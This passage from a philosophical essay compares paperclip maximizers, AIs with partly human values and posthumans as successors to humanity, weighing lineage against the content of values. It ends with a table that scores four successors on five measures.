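Even if small steps could lead from us to paperclip maximizers, our descendants might never take them. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has argued against Hanson that human biology creates a very strong bias towards certain values, and perhaps a hard limit. AIs need not share this bias, so Garfinkel concludes that anyone worried about future agents with very different and bad values has good reason to focus on AI. In the debates that Lantz retells, Katja Grace similarly suggests that an AI could have any values at all, while people can't because they are a particular kind of animal. Hanson replies that anthropology mainly shows how varied human values can be.

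A bias can matter over long periods even if it is weak in each generation. Suppose some attitude moves one step up or down at random in every generation. After 10,000 generations, it will typically be about 100 steps from where it started, and that distance will tend to keep growing. Suppose instead that biology also pulls it a tenth of the way back to its starting point each generation. It will then typically stay within two or three steps of that point, however long we wait. So people might look very varied at any given moment, as Hanson says, even if their values don't drift without limit.

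The pull lasts only as long as the biology does. Hanson expects genetic engineering to allow further changes, and he thinks uploaded humans might alter their own minds even more directly. He also accepts that AIs could in principle have any values, even if the first AIs' values stay close to ours. Garfinkel's point therefore supports a real gap between AIs and descendants who still have human bodies, but it gives much less reason to expect one between AIs and posthumans who have redesigned their brains.

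### Is lineage a separate criterion?

Some people would prefer the posthumans to an AI simply because the posthumans are our descendants. Rosa owns a bakery. Her grandson plans to replace it with a car park, while her apprentice, who is no relation, would go on baking her bread. Rosa may leave the bakery to her grandson if she cares about lineage, but she will choose the apprentice if she cares about what happens to the bakery. Neither choice seems confused, so lineage and the content of a successor's values can be separate criteria.

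Hanson's definition of descent makes lineage and content harder to separate. In his Quillette essay on AIs as our "mind children", he counts culture among our genes, so the apprentice is Rosa's descendant because she has inherited the recipes. But if descent consists of inheriting recipes, we have to ask how many and which ones, which means comparing content again. Lineage matters separately only when the content is the same. If a stranger on another continent had invented exactly the same bread, Rosa might still prefer her apprentice, because the apprentice learned it from her.

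Lineage has one advantage over endorsement as a way of sorting successors into kinds. A descendant of your descendant is always your descendant, so nobody drops out of the category. For the same reason, the category would include the contented paperclip society. This kind of lineage also can't measure how far values have moved, because someone in the hundredth generation is as much a descendant as someone in the second.

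Yudkowsky insists on inheritance for a causal reason. *Value is Fragile* argues that changing our morals for the better requires a standard of improvement, and that our standard exists only in human brains. If nobody passes it on, later changes will be noise. On this view, lineage matters because it is how valuable content reaches the future, and an AI could inherit the standard as well as a child could.

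Alexander also cares mainly about content. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a website where effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, profess no affinity for "biological humans or even the human mind structure". Alexander first thought an unbridgeable gap in values separated him from them. Then he realised he could take either side, depending on whether the AIs turned out like friendly robots from science fiction or like paperclip maximizers. Humans would have built the AIs in both cases, so their ancestry can't explain why his view changed.

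### Four successors

We now apply the five measures to four successors. The first is the paperclip maximizer. The second is an AI that is curious, honest and fond of people, but understands each of these traits slightly differently than we do. The third is a mildly changed posthuman, who has a biological brain, lives for centuries and cares more about mathematics and less about romance than we do. The last is a radically changed posthuman, a group mind that runs on chips and most wants an experience no human has ever had.

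The table marks a case "depends" when the description leaves out a fact needed to apply the measure. The maximizer and the mildly changed posthuman each have one such case, the AI with partly human values has four, and the radically changed posthuman has five. For shared concepts, the table counts only those that guide what an agent wants as an end.

| | Paperclip maximizer | AI with many partly human values | Mildly changed posthuman | Radically changed posthuman |
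|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between goals | Far, though our exact opposite would be farther | Depends on which outcomes we compare | Near, on most lists of outcomes | Depends on how we would rate experiences we can't imagine |
| Value retained under extreme optimization | Almost none | Depends on which values are wrong and how fast returns diminish | Depends on whether small differences grow into large losses | Depends on whether its ideal future contains anything we would value |
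| Shared evaluative concepts | None that guide its ends | Many, but applied differently in unusual cases | Nearly all | Depends on whether we could translate its words |
| Capacity for valuable experience | Depends on whether a machine of its design can feel | Depends on whether a machine of its design can feel | Yes | Depends on whether minds on chips can feel |
| Endorsement on reflection | Almost none in either direction | Depends on how each side reflects | Probably high in both directions | Depends on how each side reflects, and partly on what we decide |
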